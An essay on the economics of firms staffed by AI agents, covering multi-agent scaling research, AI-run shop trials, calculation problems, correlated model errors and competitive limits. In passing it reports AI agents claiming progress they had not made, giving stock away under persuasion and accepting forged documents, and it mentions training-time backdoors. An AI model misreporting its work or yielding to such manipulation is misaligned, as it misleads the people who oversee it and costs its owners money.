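Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A game in which players make objects in a fixed sequence of steps is harder to divide. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team of agents assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate members, although looking them up took almost no work, and then used much of its budget on messages.

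Over all the tasks, teams of agents did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks in a set. Better models therefore need less teamwork for any given job, but they also make possible harder jobs, which a growing firm would take on. The 45 per cent threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in results.

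The structure of the conversation matters as much as the number of agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one to eight agents that all ran on the same model and differed only in their assigned personalities, beliefs and expertise. Every agent read everything said before it, over three rounds. Four agents write 12 messages and read earlier ones a total of 66 times, whereas eight agents write 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times. With a million agents, a single round would take about 500 billion readings, one for each pair of agents.

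For the larger models, accuracy first rose with the number of agents and then fell. Li and colleagues padded the conversations to equal length to check whether longer text alone caused the decline. In one such test, on abstract algebra, teams of two agents scored 61 per cent, teams of four 73 per cent and teams of eight 65 per cent. But each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. The rising cost of adding agents is much better established than the exact number that works best.

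Setting many copies to work on the same question adds little in any case, because they tend to give the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with a standard formula from statistics,

*effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

where *ρ* is 0 if the agents' answers are independent and 1 if they always agree. At a *ρ* of 0.5, thirty agents count as 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them counts as more than 2. In debates among thirty copies of a small model, the effective number was about 1.2 on hard multiple-choice questions. On arithmetic problems it was 1.8, against about 6 for copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Only teams that mixed different models escaped the ceiling. A firm of copies would therefore gain more by giving each copy a different part of the work.

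Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested teams of much more recent models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A lead agent and its workers had to rebuild 200 existing programs that they could run but whose code they could not see. Teams in which every agent used the strongest model beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

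They gained most from extra workers who explored how the original program behaved before anybody wrote code. With a strong lead and cheap workers, two of these planners raised the score by 3.2 per cent over a single strong agent, and sixteen raised it by 7.1 per cent, so eight times as many planners brought a little more than twice the gain. Having more than four workers write or check code brought no further improvement. Radner's condition may explain this, because the lead can add one planner's discoveries to another's, whereas pieces of code have to fit together. On a smaller set of tasks that came with a ready-made plan, using workers to write code helped most.

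Letting the agents send each other messages did not raise the score, and it lowered the scores of teams made up of the cheapest model by 4.4 to 7.1 points. The lead already received each worker's results, and 84 per cent of the messages in the strongest teams went to the lead. The lead's ability mattered more. Even with cheap workers to help, a mid-range lead scored about 10 per cent below the strongest model working alone.

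Few studies go beyond a few dozen agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, though this measures token use, not the quality of the work. The main evidence of gains at a larger scale comes from MacNet, a system that limits how far information travels. According to Li and colleagues, its performance followed an S-shaped curve as it grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, rising quickly and then levelling off. Samway and colleagues mention a project that used 1,024 agents on one program. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests judging growth by what one extra agent adds and costs, much as Coase judged a firm by its next transaction. Nobody has published such a comparison for a group the size of a large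 company.

Developers already run many agents at once. In September 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of about 30,000. This shows the present scale but does not prove efficiency, because the agents may have unrelated jobs that require almost no coordination.

### Businesses run by AI agents

Trials of AI-run businesses have involved only a few agents, but unlike the laboratory studies, they test whether an AI manager helps when customers, prices and money are real. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claudius into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

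In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius used newer models and better software and reported to an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic gave the chief executive little of the credit. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it replied to customers helped more. Discounts fell sharply, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes chatted through the night about eternal transcendence. Both ran on the same underlying model, so the manager probably shared many of the worker's weaknesses.

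Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a version of the shop that the Wall Street Journal tried in its newsroom. Journalists persuaded the first version to give its stock away. Andon Labs then added the AI chief executive, which restored prices until a reporter produced forged documents from a board meeting. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again. Their shared aim did not protect them, because neither could tell that the documents were forged.

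The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up in which his co-founders and all the staff, including the chief executive, were AI agents. In *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* (2025), he describes how a passing joke about a company outing led them to exchange messages planning it until they had used up the credit that paid for them to run. The agents also claimed progress they had not made. Their meetings were useful only when he limited how many times each agent could speak. After about three months, they had a working prototype.

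## Market tests and shared errors

Anthropic could tell that Claudius ran its shop badly because the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than outside suppliers charged for them. A firm that owned its suppliers and had absorbed its competitors would have fewer outside prices to check itself against. If copies of one AI also made all the firm's decisions, they might all overlook the same mistake.

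### A fast planner and a slow test

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why an organisation needs an outside check even if it plans well. He calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". A market compares the offers people make, but somebody first has to work out what to offer. For example, a company can hire a cleaning contractor on the market, but the contractor then decides who cleans which room without holding an auction among the cleaners. Much of the thinking in an economy therefore happens inside firms, which run on plans and orders.

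Those plans can go wrong without anyone noticing. A firm judges its decisions by measures such as the number of daily users, which are available quickly but may have little to do with profit. Bankruptcy is a much slower test, but in Branwen's account no firm can cheat it for ever. A company may make millions of decisions before it fails, however, and the failure does not reveal which of them was to blame. Good decisions can be told from bad ones only across many companies, because the good ones are on average more common among the survivors.

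Branwen finds the same two levels in AI training. In one experiment, 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake. During a match, they learned from the points they earned for flags and attacks. Points came often, but an agent could earn many while its team lost. The researchers therefore added a slower process that used only wins and losses to replace weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

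In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel warns that an AI-staffed firm that grows too large may plan for goals that no longer match what the market wants. It might guard against this by making its departments compete for capital and computing power. He also thinks the balance may shift towards larger firms, because software makes successful parts of a firm easy to copy and brings feedback sooner.

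Bankruptcy becomes a weaker test as a firm grows. A rich firm can pay for its mistakes for a long time, and Branwen notes that a large company such as the retailer Sears may take decades to fail. Selection also requires many firms. If one firm ran most of an economy, few others would exist to compare it with or to take over its work if it failed.

### A component that nobody else buys or sells

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a state that owned every factory could not use them rationally. Consumers could still buy bread with money, but nobody would trade machines or materials, so these would have no prices. In *Human Action* (1949), he argued that a planner who could not calculate costs could not know whether a hydroelectric power station was the most economical way to produce energy.

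Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, stresses that this problem is separate from incentives. Even if everyone worked as hard under central direction as in a market, the planner would still need to know what to tell them to do. The argument therefore applies in full to copies that share their owner's aim.

Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, extended it to private firms in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. He imagined a company that spends 100 ounces of gold making a component (say, a motor) and 15 on labour and land to finish the product (say, a pump), which it sells for 140. If other firms sell the same motor for 103 ounces, the motor division earns 3 per cent, less than the 5 per cent the money could earn elsewhere. With the motor counted at that market price, the pump division's costs are 118 ounces, so it earns about 19 per cent. (Rothbard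 gives 29 per cent, which does not follow from his figures.) The company should move money from motors into pumps, and perhaps buy its motors from outside.

If the outside price were 125 ounces, the motor division would instead earn 25 per cent and the pump division nothing. But if nobody else makes or buys the motor, the company knows only that the two stages together turned 115 ounces into 140. Rothbard held that any internal price would then be arbitrary. He concluded that no firm in a free market could take over all the production and use of such a component, and that "One Big Firm" could never own the whole economy.

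That conclusion is too strong. Klein notes that innovative firms are especially likely to use components that nobody else makes, and such firms clearly exist. He says, more cautiously, that substitute prices contain less information than market prices. In 1996 he also found little empirical work on whether firms that use market prices internally do better in the long run. A firm can sometimes do without the missing price. If every pump needs one motor and the motor has no other use, the firm only needs to compare 140 with 115. The price matters when the firm must choose between several uses for the motor, or several ways of making it.

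### Prices the firm could compute

A firm can calculate a value, which economists call a shadow price, for something it never buys or sells. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 motors a day. Each motor brings in $60 after all other costs if it goes into a pump, and $40 if it goes into a fan. Customers will buy only 600 pumps a day but any number of fans, so the firm puts 600 motors into pumps and 400 into fans. An extra motor would go into a fan, so its shadow price is $40, and the firm should make more motors as long as each extra one costs less than that.

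With enough computing power, a firm could do the same for millions of components. Klein quotes the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who wrote in 1965 that a computer would solve a planned economy's equations in less than a second. Branwen notes that, in theory, a planning program could reach the best outcome under the same conditions that allow markets to reach it. Soviet planners lacked the computing power to try, but companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables.

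Rothbard thought computers were irrelevant to the problem because the equations describe an economy in which everyone already knows the future and nobody needs to calculate profit or loss. He was right about an important part of the problem, since the $60, the $40 and the 600 pumps in the example are forecasts. If fans go out of fashion and a motor in a fan brings in only $20, a firm that has just built a factory to make extra motors at $30 each will lose money on them. The shadow price reflects only the firm's own beliefs, while a market price also reflects the views of outsiders who stand to lose money if they are wrong. Mises made a similar point when he wrote that socialist managers could not "play speculation and investment".

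Even a very large firm would still have one outside check, the prices consumers pay. Rothbard accepted that consumer goods always have a market because there are always many consumers. The firm could start from what people pay for pumps and work back to the value of the motors, the copper and the mine. Each step back adds more forecasts, so the check is weakest for the investments furthest from the customer, such as Mises's power station.

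*Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets* argues that a world without transaction costs would have no calculation problem. AI might lower those costs. But in Coase's account, firms exist because of transaction costs, so lowering them would make a giant firm less necessary even as it made the firm's calculations easier.

### Separate accounts and rival teams

When a component has no market price, firms of people typically charge for it at cost plus a margin or let the buying and selling divisions bargain, according to Klein. Charging at cost hides waste, because a careless division charges more. If the divisions bargain through AI copies that both care only about the whole firm's profit, neither copy has a reason to hold out for a better price, so the price they agree on is another joint estimate. The firm could train each copy to favour its own division, but that would bring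 back the conflicts that copies were supposed to remove.

These difficulties affect Dai's proposal that a merged firm could keep separate accounts for its divisions and close the ones that lose money. He also wanted the divisions to charge each other efficient prices, which produced the gain in the earlier battery and torch example. The battery division sells at its cost of $20 and makes no profit. If carelessness raised its costs to $30, it would charge $30 and still break even. The pricing rule that makes the merger worthwhile therefore makes the division's accounts nearly useless as a test.

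Comparing the division with outside suppliers could reveal the waste, but not if the division were the only supplier in its field, as Shah had imagined. A firm could tolerate a few such divisions, but one that ran most of an economy would have them in almost every field.

The firm could get round this problem by setting up two motor divisions, comparing their costs and closing the worse one. It would pay some fixed costs twice and learn only which division was better, since both might be using a design that an outsider would have abandoned years ago. If the same model ran both, they would probably try similar ideas.

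Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, explain why such sameness matters. Markets and evolution produce many different approaches, and later events eliminate the bad ones. In machine learning, developers usually train a single system on the situations they foresaw. The paper connects this to Frank Knight's distinction between risks that people can measure and uncertainty that they cannot. Lehman and colleagues see nothing to stop AI developers from adopting the market's method, but a firm that did so would need its teams to differ before anyone knew which differences would matter.

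The firm could also leave some rivals in business. Klein points out that Rothbard's argument requires only one other producer of each component, so a firm that bought a tenth of its motors from an independent maker would have a market price and a comparison for its own motors. A firm with no present rivals may still face a market test if a newcomer could displace it. A contribution to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2022) criticises Mises for obscuring this possibility and overstating the importance of prices as feedback. A firm could grow very large under either kind of test, but one that bought from independent makers could not run everything.

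### One judgement repeated a thousand times

Variety among decision-makers is useful even when nobody can tell in advance who is right. Suppose a chain has 1,000 bakeries, and each manager's forecast of tomorrow's sales is typically wrong by 10 loaves, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the chain's total is typically wrong by only 10 × √1,000, or about 316 loaves. If every manager makes the same error, the total is wrong by 10,000. In general, for *N* managers with a typical error of *σ*,

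*typical error in the total = σ × √(N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ])*

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two managers' errors.

| Correlation between errors (*ρ*) | Typical error in the total (loaves) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 316 |
| 0.1 | about 3,200 |
| 0.5 | about 7,100 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Even a slight correlation between the copies' errors removes most of the benefit of having many copies. Copies in different shops would see different customers, so their errors would not match exactly. But if the model underestimates how much bread people buy before a storm, every shop will order too little on the same day, and the chain's mill will run short of flour.

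According to *Odds Law* (2026), a shared influence merely slows a majority vote's progress towards the right answer, as long as each member remains more likely to be right than wrong in every situation. If a situation misleads most members, adding more votes does not help.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of models' errors, suggests that using models from several developers does less to make judgements independent than one might expect. It compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors,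 but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The same study shows why one AI may be a poor judge of another's work. When a model graded other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A copy checking another copy's work would presumably accept such errors even more often.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This comparison is only a rough guide because every forecaster's error depends partly on the same outcome, so two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have a correlation of 1. The models are also old by now, but more recent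 tests also suggest that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

These tests mostly use exam questions with one correct answer, but many business decisions don't have one. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) looked at choices in coordination games instead. Language models' choices were much more alike than people's, even when the models gained nothing by agreeing. Such similarity could hurt a firm looking for new products, even if no single choice were a mistake.

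### When every copy fails at once

Hadfield and Koh extend the worry to the whole economy. If the same agent works in many places, within one firm or across several, its mistakes "do not wash out in the aggregate". They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when share values fell by about $1 trillion within 15 minutes and automated trading programs probably made the fall worse. Economists have models of how failures spread through supply chains and banks, but these models start from a full description of how each participant behaves, which nobody can yet give for AI agents in unfamiliar conditions.

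Shared errors could also make the market test less reliable. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to shop on people's behalf but make some mistakes. Prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out. If the agents all favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices may no longer reflect what people want. A giant firm would then be checking its plans against prices distorted by errors much like its own.

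*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives illustrative figures for the loss of variety. In its model, a firm with one agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover losses in 99 per cent of cases. The reserve per agent falls to $153 with 256 independent agents, because they rarely fail together, but only to $782 with 256 agents that share a base model. A firm of copies would still reduce its risk per agent by adding more of them, but much less than a firm with independent staff would. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that errors can build up over time in a market, because each agent reacts to conditions that the others' errors have changed.

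Deliberate attacks are a greater danger. Suppose a forged invoice has a 1 per cent chance of fooling any given manager. Among 1,000 people who judge independently, about ten will pay it. Among 1,000 identical copies the average is also ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none will pay and a 1 per cent chance that all will. A firm can absorb ten bad payments much more easily than a thousand. An attacker who could rent the same model could also test forgeries in private until one worked. A hidden flaw planted during training would be worse, because every copy would have it from the start. Bostrom expected an AI project to have no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe, which is a real advantage, but a compromised model affects every post instead of just one.

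Uniformity also makes errors easier to correct, because the firm can fix every copy at once, whereas a company of people has to retrain its managers one by one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against relying on the analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. They doubt that using one algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending makes people more likely to face rejection everywhere. However, their argument concerns fairness to applicants, which is a separate problem from a firm's exposure to a failure common to all its copies.

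### What deliberate variety would cost

The cheapest remedy for shared errors is to give copies of one model different instructions, but the evidence for it is poor. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reduce such errors in competition mathematics by having a model try different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. The firm would probably need models with different training, or at least copies that had learned from different experience.

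Using different models makes their errors somewhat more independent, but it also means using weaker models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues for choosing models partly for how little their errors overlap, since shared errors set a minimum error rate that extra models cannot reduce. But in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10 per cent of groups of three models. In every group, another member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, but voting rarely selected those answers. For routine decisions, a firm would usually do better to follow its best model. Variety is more useful where a shared failure would be disastrous, or where the firm can test several answers and keep the one that works.

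Using a variety of models would also weaken the shared aim that the case for a giant AI-staffed firm depends on. Shah raised the possibility of an economy of separate AI services, each trained for a single task, and expected conflicts of interest between them. Dai agreed, and for that reason expected competition to favour a single AGI. Mixing models from different developers would likewise bring back some of the incentive problems that copies avoid.

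A firm could limit these costs by running most of its work on copies of one model and using other models only to check large or irreversible decisions. The other models would still need information about what they were checking, and much of it would come from the copies' own reports because the other models could not easily read the copies' internal states.

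## Limits from markets, rivals, demand and scarce inputs

Even if an AI-staffed firm solved all of these problems, so that its costs per unit never rose with its size, it could still stop growing. Outside suppliers might do some of its work more cheaply, or its rivals might be just as good. Its customers might want no more of what it sold, or it might be unable to get enough electricity.

### When buying gets cheaper too

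Coase's rule compares the cost of doing a task inside the firm with the cost of buying it from outside, and AI agents may lower both. Suppose a task costs a firm $10 to do itself and $12 to buy, including the cost of finding a supplier and agreeing terms, so the firm does it itself. If AI cuts the inside cost to $1 and the outside cost to 60 cents, the firm should buy instead. It then shrinks even though its own cost has fallen by 90 per cent, because the cost of buying has fallen by 95 per cent.

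Firms often make this choice for a whole category of work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives a formula for a company deciding whether its own lawyers should handle one type of legal job. Let *F* be the yearly cost of keeping up the necessary knowledge and oversight, *c* the cost of each job done inside, and *p* the price an outside law firm charges. The company should do the work itself if it has at least

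*q\* = F/(p − c)*

jobs a year. The figures below are invented.

| | *F* | *c* | *p* | Jobs a year needed (*q\**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $600 | $1,000 | 500 |
| AI helps only the company | $100,000 | $100 | $1,000 | 111 |
| AI helps both | $100,000 | $100 | $300 | 500 |
| AI helps the law firm more | $100,000 | $100 | $200 | 1,000 |

In the third row, AI has made the work much cheaper for everyone without changing who should do it.

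In a firm staffed by copies, *F* could be very low, because a general model already has much of the knowledge that a new legal department would need. That favours doing the work in-house. But if the law firm runs the same model, *p* will be close to *c*, and the company will gain little by choosing one over the other.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025, in the same volume as Hadfield and Koh's chapter) explains why AI could make buying much cheaper. Most transaction costs come from tasks, such as negotiating and writing contracts, that AI agents might do at very low cost. While a manager might ask three suppliers for a quote, an agent could ask hundreds at once and keep negotiating for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than time.

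Shahidi and colleagues expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they do not say that firms will shrink. They expect the change only once agents can do these tasks well and cheaply, and they warn that it will be hard to make agents both capable and faithful to their users. They do not consider AI that far exceeds people in every respect, or AI's effect on the cost of producing goods and services. Their chapter strongly supports the claim that markets will become cheaper to use, but it does not show which of Coase's two costs will fall further.

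Easier transactions can also create more work. When AI lets people apply for hundreds of jobs, employers have to sort through far more applications. Shahidi and colleagues also note that price differences between sellers largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, although many economists had expected easy price comparison to eliminate them.

### The case for smaller firms

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue more directly that AI will make many firms smaller. They founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for business AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the future they describe. They disclose this and present the paper as independent academic work.

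In their model, customers tell a general AI interface what they want. A thin layer of shared technical standards passes the request to specialised agents from many competing, independent companies. Because of the shared standards, each provider needs only one link instead of one to every other provider.

Somebody also has to check the work. For a task that involves *k* providers, Klein and Wieczorek assume that

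*cost of checking = b × k^γ + d × q × k²*

The first term is the cost of checking each provider's work separately. They assume that *γ* is below 1, because providers can share ready-made tests. The second term is the cost of checking that the pieces fit together, where *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much they depend on one another. The constants *b* and *d* set the price of each kind of check. If both are 1 and *γ* is 0.5, the costs are:

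| Providers (*k*) | Independent pieces (*q* = 0) | Slightly dependent pieces (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 29.6 |
| 64 | 8 | 417.6 |

A market of specialists could therefore work well for research or drafting, where a customer can judge each piece separately. Klein and Wieczorek do not expect it to work for a bank's central ledger, where all entries must agree. They acknowledge that they assumed a *γ* below 1 rather than deriving it, and have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes.

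They also accept that AI could enlarge firms by reducing control loss, as Williamson's model describes. They expect that effect to dominate where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing. In law, medicine and software, where knowledge quickly goes out of date, they expect specialists to outcompete larger firms. A company that does only legal research can spread the cost of following new rulings over hundreds of clients. It can update its product without waiting for other departments, and its clients can leave if it falls behind.

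This reasoning is less convincing when the large firm is also staffed by AI. A firm with hundreds of divisions could spread the cost of following new rulings over all of them, as the specialist does over its clients. Klein and Wieczorek say firms are slow to replace weak internal teams partly because of office politics and worries about careers, which AI copies with a shared aim would not have. The same technical standards would also make it cheaper to connect divisions within one firm. The specialist's clearest remaining advantage is that its clients can leave, which gives it a market test that an internal department lacks.

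Klein and Wieczorek's model still allows for giant firms. They predict that a few enormous companies will pass work to many small specialists, while medium-sized firms that do both jobs struggle. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains how a company between customers and specialists could then take over the specialists' business. Whoever runs the agent that customers talk to can build its own version of a popular service, send customers to a specialist's competitors, and learn which services customers use and where those services fail. Shared technical standards don't prevent this, so a market that began with many small firms could still end up with one very large one.

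### Why contracts may stay expensive

Legal and social institutions may keep the cost of buying high even if the technology works. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan 2025), a comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, gives the example of a car maker that needs a part whose design may change. Such a part is hard to buy because the contract has to cover many possible changes. AI agents could in principle write a 20,000-page contract that did so, but Bryan asks who would sign a contract that no person could fully read, and whether that person should be liable for it. The supplier would also need to know that the agent really represented the car maker.

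*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) raises the related problem of who should answer for a decision made with AI, such as refusing a loan. The company may have to defend the decision later, but if one supplier's agent gathered the facts, another's assessed them and a third's made the recommendation, responsibility may be unclear. The company may therefore prefer to keep the work in-house, even if buying it would be cheaper.

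Bryan also expects workers to hide information from the agent and to lobby it. A firm staffed by AI copies would avoid both problems, but it would still need enforceable contracts with outsiders. If the law adapts slowly, the cost of organizing work inside the firm could fall well before the cost of contracting with outsiders, and AI-staffed firms could grow larger than they would after the law caught up. Bryan expects the benefits of AI agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years.

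### Rivals with equally good copies

A firm staffed by brilliant AI copies gains no market share from them if its rivals can run equally good copies. Whether they can depends partly on whether AI development is a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Railways are the classic example, because a second line between the same two towns costs a great deal and adds little. Some legal scholars believe AI is similar, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. They also expect the developer with the most users to collect the most data, improve its model and attract still more users.

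Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They compare the cost of training with the size of the market, using rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. If two developers split that market and each trained a model, they would spend $7 billion in total instead of $6 billion. One developer would still be cheaper, so the example meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, but the revenue is large enough to support both.

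Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They estimate that developers who give their models away match the best models about six months later. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A little over a year and a half after its release, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

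A follower's model may still cost more to run. In Epoch AI's formula for the returns to computing power, with *c* equal to 1, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs ten times as much computing power to produce the same output when it runs. Better training methods eventually close that gap, but the leader may have a better model by then. The value of a six-month lead also depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, a six-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one. If progress is very fast, the leader could use those six months to win customers that its rivals never win back, especially if it kept its best model for itself instead of selling access.

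Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data protects the leader much. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Well-designed problems are the scarce resource, and a rival's engineers can design them too. But Goldstein and Salib allow that data from real work could matter again. A model learning to be an electrician, for example, might have to watch real jobs on video and direct a person doing the work.

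That exception could cover much of what an AI-staffed firm does. Its copies would learn from serving customers and running machines, and what one learned could improve them all through the feedback loop that Hadfield and Koh describe. A rival could rent the same model but could not buy that experience. Klein and Wieczorek give examples of what records of such experience contain, including why particular contracts failed and which clauses delayed negotiations. If, as Patel says, the millionth copy learns little that is new, this advantage would weaken more in common tasks than in rare ones.

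Some other advantages also take years to build. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that anyone can rent computing power, but a company that sells AI for accounting also needs trusted records, evidence that will satisfy a regulator and a qualified accountant willing to sign the result. They recall that EMI invented the CT scanner, but GE and Siemens were better placed to profit from it because they had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks.

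These barriers would protect a giant AI-staffed firm in the industries it already served, but they would also protect specialists in the industries it wanted to enter. A system for documenting company audits is of no use in a hospital, so the firm would have to build such assets separately in each industry or buy companies that already had them.

### Demand and the need for new industries

A firm that wants an ever larger share of the economy cannot avoid entering new industries, because people will buy only so much of any one product. Its share of the economy is

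*share = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …*

where each *w* is an industry's share of total output and each *s* is the firm's share of that industry. If a firm supplies the whole of an industry that accounts for 0.5 per cent of output, it has 0.5 per cent of the economy. To reach 30 per cent, it would need to supply the whole of 60 such industries, or half of 120.

Lower costs do not necessarily increase a firm's share of the economy. Suppose a firm can produce so cheaply that it cuts its price by 90 per cent, and customers buy three times as much. They now spend 70 per cent less on the product and can spend the savings on things that are still expensive. The firm's share of the economy in money terms has fallen, even though its output has tripled.

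Some of those things may be services that people want from other people, which an AI-staffed firm cannot provide. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Cunningham doubts that this preference is strong, since people already listen to recordings instead of local musicians and buy factory-made furniture instead of locally made pieces. He adds that the preference would not stop the output of other goods from growing. It would still put part of people's spending out of reach of any AI-staffed firm, however efficient.

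AI may make new industries easier to enter. Hadfield and Koh suggest that skills an AI agent learns in one industry may be useful in others, and that cheaper coordination would let one firm maintain a wider range of abilities. They describe a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their abilities or split to divide them. In the model, as keeping different abilities in one firm becomes cheaper and different markets come to value similar abilities, the economy suddenly changes from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

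If real economies behave like this, a long period of nearly stable firm sizes is weak evidence that sizes will stay the same. But the model ends with a few large firms rather than one. Hadfield and Koh also caution that a large firm need not have the power to raise prices. A firm can be very large in total and still face strong competition in every industry it serves.

AI research could also create new industries. The first firm in each would make all the sales until others could copy its product.

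Differences in taste are a weaker limit. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer the personality of Anthropic's Claude to that of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that customers may pay for both. These differences make it hard for one product to win the whole market, but one firm could sell several products with different personalities.

### Computing power, energy, land and time

Every copy needs computer chips and electricity, and much of what the firm sells will also need materials and land. In his essay, Cunningham imagines AI that can do every task a person can, including physical work through robots. He starts with the equivalent of 100 million human workers and doubles the number every year. He expects the economy's output would soon roughly double every year too, but that fixed supplies of land, energy and minerals would eventually hold back growth.

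How severely they do so depends on whether anything can replace them. Economists often assume that it can, at least in part. Let *X* stand for workers and machines and *R* for land, and suppose that

*output ∝ X^0.9 × R^0.1*

With the same land, doubling *X* raises output by 87 per cent instead of 100. Ten doublings raise it about 500 times instead of about 1,000, so the shortage of land slows growth but doesn't stop it. But if every motor needs a kilogram of copper and there is no substitute, motor production cannot grow faster than the supply of copper.

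Physical processes also take time. Wheat needs a growing season, concrete has to harden, and a drug trial has to last long enough to show whether patients recover. More copies of an AI could plan this work better or run more of it at once, but they could not make wheat ripen sooner.

A scarce input limits the output of the whole economy, but does not by itself stop one firm from taking a larger share of that output. Suppose a region has 100 units of electricity. A giant AI-staffed firm can produce $3 of goods from each unit, and its rivals can produce $2, so the region's output cannot exceed $300. Ignoring other costs, the rivals can pay at most $2 a unit, so the giant can outbid them for all 100 units and take the whole market. If electricity were plentiful, the rivals could buy some too and might survive. Scarcity can therefore increase concentration when one firm produces more value from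 each unit of the scarce input than its rivals do.

A scarce input does limit a firm's share when somebody else controls it. In the example, the electricity company could charge the giant nearly $3 a unit and take most of the gain. Goldstein and Salib leave chips, electricity and cloud computing out of their case against natural monopoly, though they acknowledge that the chip and cloud computing markets look more concentrated than the market for AI models. This omission is important for the size of AI-staffed firms because, if all firms can run equally good models, the amount of work each can do depends on its computing power. A firm that owned most of the world's advanced chips could outgrow its rivals without a better model, while a firm that had to buy its chips would depend on a supplier that could also sell to those rivals.

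Slow construction can also protect rivals. If a leading firm needs two years to double its data centres, and rivals can match its model after six months, they can catch up before it can use that model to double in size. They would still need data centres of their own, so slow construction helps established rivals more than newcomers.

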